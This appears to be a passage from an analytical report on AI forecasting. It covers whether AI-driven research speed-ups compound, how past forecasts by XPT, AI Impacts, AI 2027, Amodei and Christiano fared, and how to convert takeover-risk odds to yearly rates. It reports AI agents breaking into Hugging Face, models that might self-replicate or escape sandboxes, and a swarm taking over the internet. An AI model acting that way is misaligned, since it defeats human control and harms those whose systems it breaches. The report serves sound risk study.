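Better models can do more of the research, but each further improvement tends to be harder to find. Whether a speed-up grows or fades depends on which effect is larger. Suppose AI has already doubled the pace of research, and each year's worth of progress at the old pace lets AI speed up research by another 25% but makes the next year's worth 10% harder. The first year's worth then takes 6 months, the second 5.3 and the third 4.6, and six years' worth takes 2.2 years. If each year's worth instead adds a 10% speed-up and makes the next 25% harder, each takes longer than the last, and six years' worth takes 4.2 years.

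The published evidence doesn't establish either percentage. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. According to thezvi, Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so the finding that matters most to a forecast of compounding is among the hardest for outsiders to check.

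In its September post on research acceleration, OpenAI argues that bottlenecks will matter more as agents take over more work, because the tasks agents are worst at will take up a growing share of researchers' effort. In the earlier example, where AI does half the work, even an infinitely fast AI could only double the overall pace. Computing power is another limit, because agents can write experiments faster than a company can buy chips to run them. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but its computing power had also grown a great deal, so the record doesn't show how much the agents contributed.

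A feedback loop could start long before AI does research alone. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for missing the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR's later findings fit this criticism, since Anthropic's staff said that AI helps mainly as an assistant. In a history of its own work, Anthropic lists a future stage called "closing the loop", in which models build and train their successors, and dates it "20XX?".

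One year of data is not enough to tell whether AI progress has settled at about twice its old pace or is still accelerating. Anthropic's average of 1.9 times the old pace could mean that the pace jumped to 1.9 last October and stayed there, or that it climbed steadily from 1 to 2.8 over the year. In the first case, the next 12 months would bring about two years of progress at the old pace. In the second, they would bring 3.7 years of progress if the pace kept climbing by the same amount.

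AI progress can speed up without a feedback loop, as the adoption of reasoning models shows. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by those models. This change of method seems to have raised the pace once. Epoch AI reports that the best scores on its index have since risen in a straight line, whereas a compounding loop would bend the line upwards. However, Epoch can only include models it can test, so a bend that began inside AI companies this summer might not show yet.

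People who expect AI to take over AI research soon mostly extrapolate a different curve, the share of Anthropic's research that its models lead. In a post that thezvi quotes, Todd extrapolates that Claude will lead most internal research by mid-2027 and that research will plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year. thezvi reads METR's report as implying that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, though he lists several ways this could fail to happen. A share can't rise above 100%, and the last tasks to be automated are usually the hardest, so such a curve will probably flatten before it gets there, though nobody knows at what level.

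### The work that computers can't grade

METR's finding covers tasks that a program or a language model can score. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warned the acceleration might not extend to messier tasks. The difference between the two kinds of task can be large even in programming. In March, METR reported that maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

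Some of the most important research work, such as choosing which ideas to test, is hard to score. Whether the speed-up compounds depends partly on how well AI agents can do this work. OpenAI's staff still consider themselves better at it than their agents, and TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that the agents' apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

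OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the study, staff who worked on the first stage of training said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Staff in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea. These recollections are weak evidence, and two models are too few to show a trend. But if AI contributed more of the main ideas with each new model, that would be a better sign of a self-sustaining loop than any increase in the amount of code.

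### From research speed to dates for controls

Naam's rule of thumb is that about five points on the Epoch index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. At Epoch's pace of 14 points a year, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months. It doubles every 3.7 months at OpenAI's pace of 16.4 points a year, and every 2.1 months at 28 points, twice Epoch's pace.

In the earlier table, Mythos Preview was 5.7 doublings short of the illustrative 160-hour threshold at 80% success. Closing that gap from March 2026 would take about 24 months at Epoch's pace, 21 at OpenAI's and 12 at the doubled pace. OpenAI's result brings the date forward by only about three months, while a speed-up like Anthropic's across the whole industry would bring it forward by a year. Neither estimate includes compounding.

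Faster research could also improve the controls. In the earlier example, where controls improved a third as fast as models, the gap closed by one doubling every six months. If only the models speed up, doubling every two months instead of every four, the gap closes by one doubling every 2.4 months. If controls also improve twice as fast, it closes by one doubling every three months.

Controls that only match the models' acceleration therefore still fail in half the time. To last until the original date, they would have to improve four times as fast as before. The documented time that OpenAI's staff spent on safety and alignment research rose by 77% from January to September, but that increase doesn't show how much longer the controls would hold.

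### Evidence that would settle it

Another year of comparable data would make it much easier to tell whether the pace of progress has doubled and stayed constant or is still climbing, because the two paths would by then be nearly two years of progress apart. Forecasters would also need the evidence on bottlenecks, particularly how much Anthropic's methods have improved for a given amount of computing. McCandlish's worry about giving rivals a roadmap applies most strongly to this evidence. An outside body bound to secrecy could check the material without publishing it, and thezvi wants Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

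The companies would also have to use the same measure. OpenAI argues that laboratories should have to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement. In late November it published figures on how well its models predict text after the first stage of training, and proposed that other developers do the same. thezvi welcomes this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but points out that the score doesn't reflect anything a model learns in later training. The score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Companies also divide text into units differently, which makes their scores hard to compare.

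OpenAI's scores have improved sharply since GPT-5.3, which thezvi counts as further evidence of acceleration. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, suspects the shape of the graph may result from how the scores were measured, and OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test text. An agreed set of texts and units would remove some of these problems.

Results on ill-defined tasks will be the hardest to get because people need time to judge them. One possible test would give agents and human researchers the same computing budget and the same open question, then ask specialists to choose the results worth building on without knowing who produced them. If AI improved as quickly on that test as it does on graded tasks, the case that gains in research speed compound would be much stronger. If it lagged by years, human judgement could limit how much research speeds up, even while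 agents kept getting better at finding holes in a sandbox.

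## How earlier forecasts turned out

Enough AI forecasts have come due to show where forecasters tend to go wrong. In 2022, most forecasters expected models to pass difficult tests much later than they did. Several later forecasts, about what AI would achieve in laboratories and software companies, predicted faster progress than occurred. Very few people have made dated, testable forecasts that AI would defeat its safety controls, so there is little evidence of how accurate such forecasts are.

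### Models that could survive on their own

Amodei made one of the closest attempts in The Ezra Klein Show's *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?* in April 2024. Anthropic had by then defined AI safety levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels for dangerous viruses. Each higher level requires the company to do more safety research and pass more tests. Its models were then at ASL-2.

According to a transcript posted online as *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*, Amodei guessed that ASL-3, which covered misuse in biology and hacking, "could easily happen this year or next year". He thought ASL-4 "could happen anywhere from 2025 to 2028". For autonomy, a model would reach ASL-4 when various measures showed it was "pretty close to being able to replicate and survive in the wild".

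Amodei's first guess was right. Anthropic put ASL-3 protections in place in May 2025, but as a precaution, before it had established that the model needed them. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he had some control over whether his forecast came true.

Amodei's ASL-4 forecast is still open, because its period runs to the end of 2028. It will be hard to score even then, because he gave no odds and admitted that Anthropic had not fully specified the level. A model could also reach ASL-4 without being able to replicate, by giving a state such as North Korea a large military advantage. The government-backed review of February 2026 found that models could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves, and in July OpenAI could still shut down its agents. The early part of the period has passed without clear evidence of a model surviving in the wild, which is consistent with a range that ends in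 2028.

This Week Health's *Anthropic CEO Says That by Next Year, AI Models Could Be Able*, which summarises a Futurism article, reduced Amodei's range of "anywhere from 2025 to 2028" to "by next year" in its headline. Anyone who scored his forecast from that headline would mark him wrong for something he did not say.

He made a more ordinary prediction in the same interview, that models would start booking travel and restaurants and taking other actions on people's computers within three to 18 months, "with increasing levels of ability". OpenAI released such an agent 15 months later, in July 2025, with an animation of it booking a trip. The prediction was right if a first version is enough, though few people used the agent.

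Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024) is closer to a proper forecast of this kind. It predicts when models would pass particular tests, including tests of self-proliferation, meaning the ability to spread and keep running without help. Somebody would have to run the same tests on newer models to score those predictions, because news of incidents can't settle them. A pass would show only that a model could do the separate tasks when told to, not that it could do them against defenders who wanted to stop it.

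### Tests that models passed early

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the 2022 tournament mentioned earlier, brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists. By September 2025 the organisers could score 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results. Four of the scored questions concern AI tests, and three of these are about MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is about a gold medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

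| What happened | Odds from superforecasters | Odds from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four results were related, since a forecaster who underestimated language models in general would have got all four wrong. It is therefore fairer to treat them as something like one surprise than to multiply their probabilities, which would give one in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about one in 500 for the experts. On average, the superforecasters gave each result a 9.7% chance and the experts gave it 24.6%. On that basis, someone who had trusted both groups equally should now favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 72% to 28%, a real difference but far from a decisive one.

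The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. So caution about technology in general doesn't explain their AI forecasts.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still did not clearly beat the trend rule. Many questions suited these rules because they were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Even so, the results give some support to the trend calculations described earlier, at least over two or three years.

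The AI Impacts surveys give a longer record. In 2016, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, and Alexander graded their answers about seven years later in *Through a Glass Darkly*. They had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. They expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and he judged that it did so that year. The only milestone that fell outside the range they were 90% sure of was beating the best humans at the video game Angry Birds, which AI had still not done.

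AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, mostly with different researchers, and this time the forecasts were very inaccurate. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than expected and none later, and eight of the nine fell outside the 90% range. Some had already been reached when the survey was taken. Three judges agreed that in 2019 AI had played poker well enough to win the World Series, which the researchers expected to happen in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and met five more milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

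Respondents may have been confused to find old achievements on the list, but that can't explain their answers on the five milestones that ChatGPT met. Alexander suspects that many of them gave a number of years that sounded reasonable for a problem of that difficulty. Someone who always says "six years" will look accurate in 2016 but wrong in 2022. Between the two surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later, about half as far as it would have moved if everyone had repeated the same number of years.

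In biology, underestimating AI progress affected a forecast of danger. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 biosecurity and biology experts and 22 top generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. Most thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model matched such a team in April 2025, within months of the survey.

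The median expert had put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI passed that test. Once AI had passed, anyone still quoting 0.3% was, because of an error about timing, using one fifth of the figure implied by the experts' own reasoning.

The most recent underestimate concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR then estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the two were measuring the same thing, Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low, though it could still be right because the top of his range matches the bottom of METR's.

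### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about how well AI could help people do virology lab work, which is different from passing a written test. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete basic laboratory tasks related to making viruses. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the chatbots available in the summer of 2025. Before the results were in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters how many novices would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

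The median forecast was that 12% of participants would succeed without chatbots and 27% with them. In the trial, 6.6% succeeded without chatbots (roughly five people) and 5.2% with them (roughly four). With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from chatbots, but it showed nothing close to the expected doubling.

Superforecasters came closest here, with 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. This reverses the order on the four AI tests, where the specialists had done better. Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small and that this is a single result, so it doesn't prove that generalists are better at predicting practical effects. But it is a reason not to assume that one group deserves more trust on every question about AI.

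These 77 forecasters initially put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. That matched the baseline in the earlier study, although AI had by then passed the test that the earlier forecasters had said would raise the chance to 1.5%. The two groups contained different people and the definitions differ slightly, so the figures don't show that any forecaster was inconsistent. But they suggest that the forecasts experts make for a hypothetical event are a poor guide to what experts say once it has happened. After seeing the trial results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate, nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

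Forecasters also overshot on some tests after they had adjusted to the surprises of 2022 and 2023. In a survey about progress in 2025, participants expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, but the best model reached 81%. They underestimated the AI companies' revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* concludes that the overshoot isn't a reason for forecasters as a whole to change their views much. It also found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to expect higher benchmark scores, although someone who thinks the benchmarks don't measure what matters could expect very high scores and a late date.

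Amodei's best-known overshoot was about programming. At the Council on Foreign Relations event *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* on 10 March 2025, he said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in 12. He didn't say whose code, but if he meant all software, the 90% forecast had plainly failed by September 2025. Anthropic, which uses AI for programming as heavily as anyone, reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026.

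Yet the same post puts that share in the low single digits before February 2025. A forecaster who predicted in March 2025 that little would change would have been much further off about Anthropic than Amodei was. Amodei was wrong about the date and how far the change would spread, but right that it would be large and fast. Marking his forecast simply "false" leaves out what he got right, but a reader deciding in 2025 whether to stop hiring programmers by September needed the date to be right.

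*2025 in AI predictions* collects bolder claims that failed. It marks as mostly false Elon Musk's prediction that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", though it notes that AI's uneven abilities make this hard to judge. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that in 2025 an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. None did. A single miss at 60% is only weak evidence of poor forecasting, and collections like this tend to include predictions that were memorable because they were extreme.

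Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 will be tested very soon. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true, and gives Anthropic some credit for making it. The essay defines "powerful AI" precisely enough that the prediction could be proved wrong, and describes what progress through 2027 would have to look like for the prediction to be likely.

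### How *AI 2027* scored

Kokotajlo became known as a forecaster through a 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises it as almost entirely right but lists some misses. Two events happened earlier than he predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, not 2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025. The wave of AI propaganda he predicted did not arrive. The praise isn't independent, because Astral Codex Ten's author helped write *AI 2027*, but the dates are easy to check.

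The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In February 2026 it scored its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantity it calculated a pace, where 1 means progress was on schedule and 0.5 means it was half as fast as predicted. The headline figure was about 0.65.

That number depends on several choices. The mean across all 15 individual predictions is 0.75, and the median is 0.84. But seven of the 15 were about computing power, which mostly grew as predicted. The group preferred to average by category so that computing power wouldn't dominate, and this gave results between 0.58 and 0.66.

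The time horizon forecast shows how much a grade can depend on the way a prediction was originally presented. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the group's model, or roughly on schedule. But the group's published graph contained an error, and the horizon was growing at only 0.66 times the pace of the line on that graph, about a third slower than forecast.

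Programming scores rose more slowly than predicted. In the scenario, the best model scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted.

The forecast of how much AI would speed up AI research lowered the grade most, and AI Futures Project mainly revised its estimate of the starting point. It later explained that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high because it had written the scenario before seeing METR's trial of early-2025 tools, in which programmers took longer with AI than without it. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was close to its original estimate for the start of that year.

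The prediction that seemed furthest behind in February was at least close to schedule by the autumn. *AI 2027* predicted that AI's help would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In October 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's finished models were improving at about double the earlier pace, which thezvi called several months ahead of the scenario. The two measures aren't identical, because METR's includes improvement for any reason. The group had already raised its overall grade by August, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts actual progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace.

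At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, the climb from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of within 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Progress can therefore be about a third slower than forecast and delay the outcome by only a year or two, which gives little support to critics who expected nothing of the kind before 2050.

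The written predictions are harder to grade, and the forecasters graded their own. They considered most of them on schedule. One reader objected in the comments that the forecasters had predicted "frequent" updates to models without defining "frequent", and gave them a B or B minus. The forecasters conceded that they had been wrong about the race between companies, having imagined a leader three to nine months ahead when the real gap was zero to two months.

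One prediction in the scenario bears directly on safety controls. It was that the training that teaches a model to program and browse on its own would also make it a good hacker. In February the group judged that models were very good at helping human hackers but that it was "unclear how good AIs are on their own". Five months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which answers much of that question and supports the prediction. But the prediction covered only hacking skill, which a model can have without ever getting out of a sandbox.

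### Seventy years of dates for human-level AI

Predictions of human-level AI go back to the 1950s, and until recently every one that came due was wrong. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, two researchers of AI risk, studied 95 of them. More than a third put human-level AI roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, whether that was in 1965 or 2005. They also reported, mistakenly, that expert predictions could not be told apart from amateur ones, and many people have repeated this claim. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced the mistake to a mix-up in a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her.

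Once corrected, this study isn't evidence for the claim, discussed in the earlier section on sceptics, that experts know nothing useful about the date. The claim may still be true. The correction doesn't affect the clustering of dates, which resembles what Alexander calls Platt's Law. This half-serious rule says that powerful AI is always 30 years away, which is soon enough to interest an audience and late enough that the speaker will have retired.

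Since 2016 the AI Impacts respondents have broken that rule. Their forecast for when machines could do every task was 2061 in the first survey, about 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, so the predicted wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. Their forecast for when machines would do every occupation moved in the wrong direction, from 2138 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022, while the date for tasks moved a year earlier. A forecast that can move 26 years later during six years of rapid progress probably contains very little information.

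In 2016 the median respondent expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, and in 2022 the median was 2037. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into such a journal that year. By the summer, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she thought this prediction had clearly proved wrong, although on closer inspection she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed. If AI had roughly reached that level by then, the 2016 median was about 40 years too late and the 2022 median about 10.

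### Revising a forecast

Christiano's forecasts from 2023 and 2026 don't show how much his view changed, because they are for different events. In 2023 he told Patel, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, that there was a 15% chance by 2030 of AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a large part of a star's energy. In September 2026 he gave a 15% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years.

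His forecasts of AI capabilities make a better comparison. In 2023 he gave the Dyson-sphere milestone a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040, and he thought human-level AI would have to come only a few years before it. By November 2026 he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. That is a very large change, even allowing for the difference between the two milestones.

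Christiano had warned that the 2023 figures were months old and "pretty made up". When he rebuilt the forecast from its parts during the interview, he got closer to 60% than 40% for 2040, and said he had no idea which figure he would endorse. He complained that there was no trend to extrapolate in useful intellectual work, and said he would shift his estimate each time he saw what a much larger model could do. He expected AI's earnings to become a better guide once systems were doing real jobs. Most of that evidence has since arrived, and his estimate moved in the direction he had said it would. Forecasters should respond to evidence this way, but that doesn't show that he moved by the right amount.

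Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing it. The group's dates moved later during 2025, and by February 2026 Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming was 2029, while Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In November Kokotajlo again expected an intelligence explosion in 2027.

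Press coverage made the first of these moves look bigger than it was. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported a revised forecast of autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that several such articles contained substantial errors. Some journalists had mistaken the default dates on the group's website, which were Lifland's, for Kokotajlo's. Others had compared the year Kokotajlo previously considered most likely with his new median.

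The most likely year and the median can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 15% chance of happening in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and 6% in 2031. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2031, when the total first passes 50%. A reporter who sees 2027 in one article and 2031 in the next may write that the forecaster has pushed the date back four years, even though the forecast hasn't changed. The group accepted some of the blame for this confusion because it had not displayed both kinds of date prominently.

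One sign that forecasters are reacting to the news rather than learning is that their changes keep going the same way, since a forecaster who expects to have an earlier date next year should adopt it now. The AI Impacts dates for tasks have moved earlier all three times, which hints that respondents were slow to take in what was already known. Three moves are too few to be sure, and the largest, 13 years between 2022 and 2023, came after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT was news to the public, but anyone following the field could already have seen much of what it could do. Some respondents evidently weren't following the field, since they thought poker was still unsolved.

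Swinging back and forth can also be a fault. If a forecaster starts at 50% for an event by a fixed date and the answer arrives all at once, the forecast jumps by 0.5, which is 0.25 when squared. When every change reflects real evidence, the squares of the changes add up on average to the same 0.25, however many steps the forecaster takes. (For a starting probability p, the total is p × (1 − p).) The squares of ten 20-point swings add up to 0.4. One forecaster could reach that total through an unlucky run of evidence, but a group that did so on many questions would be overreacting.

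Nobody can apply this to Kokotajlo yet, because he mostly publishes medians, and a two-year change in a median could reflect a small or a large change in probability. His reversal is compatible with good judgement, since the evidence on research speed did look worse for the scenario in February and better in the autumn. It would be easier to believe that he was following the evidence if he had written in February what result would bring him back to 2027.

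Many people shortened their timelines when they read METR's study of Anthropic, but thezvi barely changed his. He argued that others were wise to update so much but had made a mistake by not doing so earlier, since the signs had been there for months. He was already alarmed, which made this easier for him to say. Some of the surprise was also reasonable, because the study included figures for unreleased models that outsiders had never seen.

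### What carries over to forecasts about controls

The XPT results give no reason to trust people more about catastrophe because they predicted benchmarks well. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various long-term risks and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of forecasters had no distinctive view on whether AI would destroy humanity. Optimists may therefore still be right about takeover, even if they missed the Olympiad result and pessimists predicted it.

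The benchmark record is more relevant to a strict bypass, because finding a flaw in a sandbox is a technical task, like many of the tests that models passed years earlier than forecast. Anyone who predicts that AI won't have this skill for another decade should therefore explain why that prediction is better than the 2022 ones. Loss of control involves messier work, so the laboratory trial is the closer comparison. In that trial, forecasters greatly overestimated how well novices would do with a chatbot's help. The comparison is still loose, because an AI agent acting on its own would not be held back by a novice.

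Some researchers have tried to connect the short-run questions to the large ones. In one project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their minds. This is more useful than collecting more predicted dates, because each side has to say in advance what evidence would count against its view.

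More XPT questions come due in 2030. The best known is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that superforecasters put the chance at 1% and domain experts, of whom only five answered, put it at 9%. If Bostrom says yes, the superforecasters will have made another bad miss on AI, but his answer won't show whether anyone can still shut the system down.

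## How to weigh a particular claim

Most people meet a forecast about AI as one sentence and one number. Eight steps make it possible to compare that number with others:

1. Find the original wording.
2. Name the event.
3. List the conditions.
4. Separate "could" from "will".
5. Ask what evidence is public.
6. Convert the odds to a yearly rate.
7. Compare the claim with sources that don't depend on the speaker.
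8. Write down in advance what would change one's mind.

Three claims from earlier sections make good test cases: Christiano's odds of takeover, Amodei's warning about the internet, and the LEAP panel's forecast of a major harmful event.

### From the headline back to the sentence

The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, makes Christiano's figure sound like a point estimate. In the transcript that Patel (2026) published in *Paul Christiano*, he says "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He was choosing between two sizes of risk, so 4% or 20% would also fit. He gives odds in the same way in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, where he puts his own research nonprofit's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%. Constantin quotes the full sentence further down, so the headline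 misleads only people who stop there. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports the figure simply as "a 10% chance".

He is fairly clear about which event he means. When Patel asked whether he meant AIs "taking over or disempowering humanity", he said yes. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that in September he had warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Those two events are similar enough to compare, but the LEAP panel's event, 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, is much smaller.

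Amodei's event is less clearly defined. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, doesn't say what share of the world's computers a swarm would have to control, or for how long, to have taken over the internet. He worries about what a swarm "could be capable of", but FOX 11 Los Angeles' headline, *Anthropic CEO warns AI could take over the internet within a year*, omits both the worry and the word "capable".

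The conditions on a prediction get lost even more easily. In the Christiano and Wiblin transcript, Christiano's coin-flip estimate applied if we build AI "as quickly as we can in the easiest way we can", and he set no deadline. Wiblin's introduction instead says the 50% applies if people take no "significant additional precautions". EconoTimes gives the condition as companies failing to take "proactive steps" and adds a three-year deadline.

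Companies that kept today's precautions and added none would meet both of the reworded conditions. They would not meet the original one, because some of today's precautions already slow them down. The rewording therefore attaches the 50% to a much more likely world than the one Christiano described. His own numbers suggest that he thought the fastest path fairly unlikely. If the coin flip does cover three years, his overall figure of 15% from September leaves room for at most a 30% chance of that path, since 30% of 50% is already 15%. (He may have changed his mind by November.)

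In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi (2026) writes that the risk of losing control in the next year is over 10% if developers don't slow down significantly, and that they probably won't. That is a reasonable inference from what Christiano said. But an overall forecast based on it combines the views of two people, because the prediction that developers probably won't slow down is thezvi's own.

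The three claims differ most in whether they are about what AI could do or what will happen. Amodei's is entirely about ability. So is a remark by Christiano in October, when he told BetaKit and other reporters that there might soon be systems that humanity could hardly resist "if they wanted to escape human control". His takeover odds are for systems both trying to take over and succeeding. The LEAP forecast is about whether an event happens, regardless of what the AI involved was able or inclined to do.

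### What anyone can check

Christiano has three recent reasons for alarm, and anyone can read the material behind two of them, the AI-written mathematics and the investigations of the Hugging Face attack. The third is METR's study of Anthropic, for which he has to trust METR. In the passages that thezvi quotes, he reports METR's claim that the internal data "paints the same picture" as very noisy public benchmarks, but Anthropic removed most of that data from the published version. Christiano may also know things from OpenAI's safety committee, but he said he was speaking as a private citizen and hasn't claimed to have secret evidence, so readers shouldn't assume he does.

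His argument for an immediate pause in improving training algorithms rests on a claim that can be partly checked. He says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got inside the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Constantin notes that Patel cited researchers who had used Claude to reach OpenAI's internal code. This supports his claim that security is weak, but it is only indirect evidence about takeover, because theft by people differs from escape by a model.

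Outside investigators have described what July's swarm did, but nobody has published a calculation that leads from there to Amodei's warning of a swarm holding the whole internet within 12 months. It would need to estimate how fast the agents could take over machines and how fast defenders could clean them, since a botnet grows only while the first rate exceeds the second. Without such a calculation, Amodei's timing is the judgement of someone with unusually good access.

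LEAP is the easiest of the three to examine because the Forecasting Research Institute publishes the questions, the answers and many of the panelists' reasons. Those reasons could still be wrong. The experts gave the harmful event a 62% chance by 2050, while members of the public who answered the same question gave it 35%, and both groups relied on judgment rather than a formula.

### Converting the odds to a yearly rate

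Forecasts over different periods are easier to compare as a chance per year. Suppose the event has the same chance of happening in each year that begins without it. The chance of getting through T years is then the chance of getting through one year, multiplied by itself T times. If the forecast gives a probability p over those T years, it follows that:

yearly chance = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T)

A 50% chance over three years is equivalent to about a 21% chance each year, if the chance is the same every year. The chance of the event not happening in a given year is then the cube root of 0.5, or 0.794. Dividing 50% by three gives 17%, which is too low because the later years only count if the event hasn't already happened.

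Converting a prediction to an annual rate can show that a paraphrase has changed it. In Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*, the AI scientist Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans at over 10% "within the next decade". The article paraphrases this as 10% "by the end of the decade". A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, but 10% by the end of 2030 is about 2.4% a year, more than double the rate.

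| Forecast | Event | Odds as stated | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's coin flip, read as covering three years | Takeover, on the fastest path | 50% | 21% |
| The same, read as covering 10 years | Takeover, on the fastest path | 50% | 7% |
| Christiano, September | Catastrophic loss of control | 15% over three years | 5% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Over 10% in a decade | Over 1% |
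| LEAP experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | About 15% by 2031 | 3% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | More than a tenth of humanity dies | 5% by 2050 | 0.2% |
| Amodei | Swarm able to take over the internet | None | Cannot be calculated |

A constant rate is a simplification. Christiano's 5%, for example, is the average of a first year at 4% and two riskier ones.

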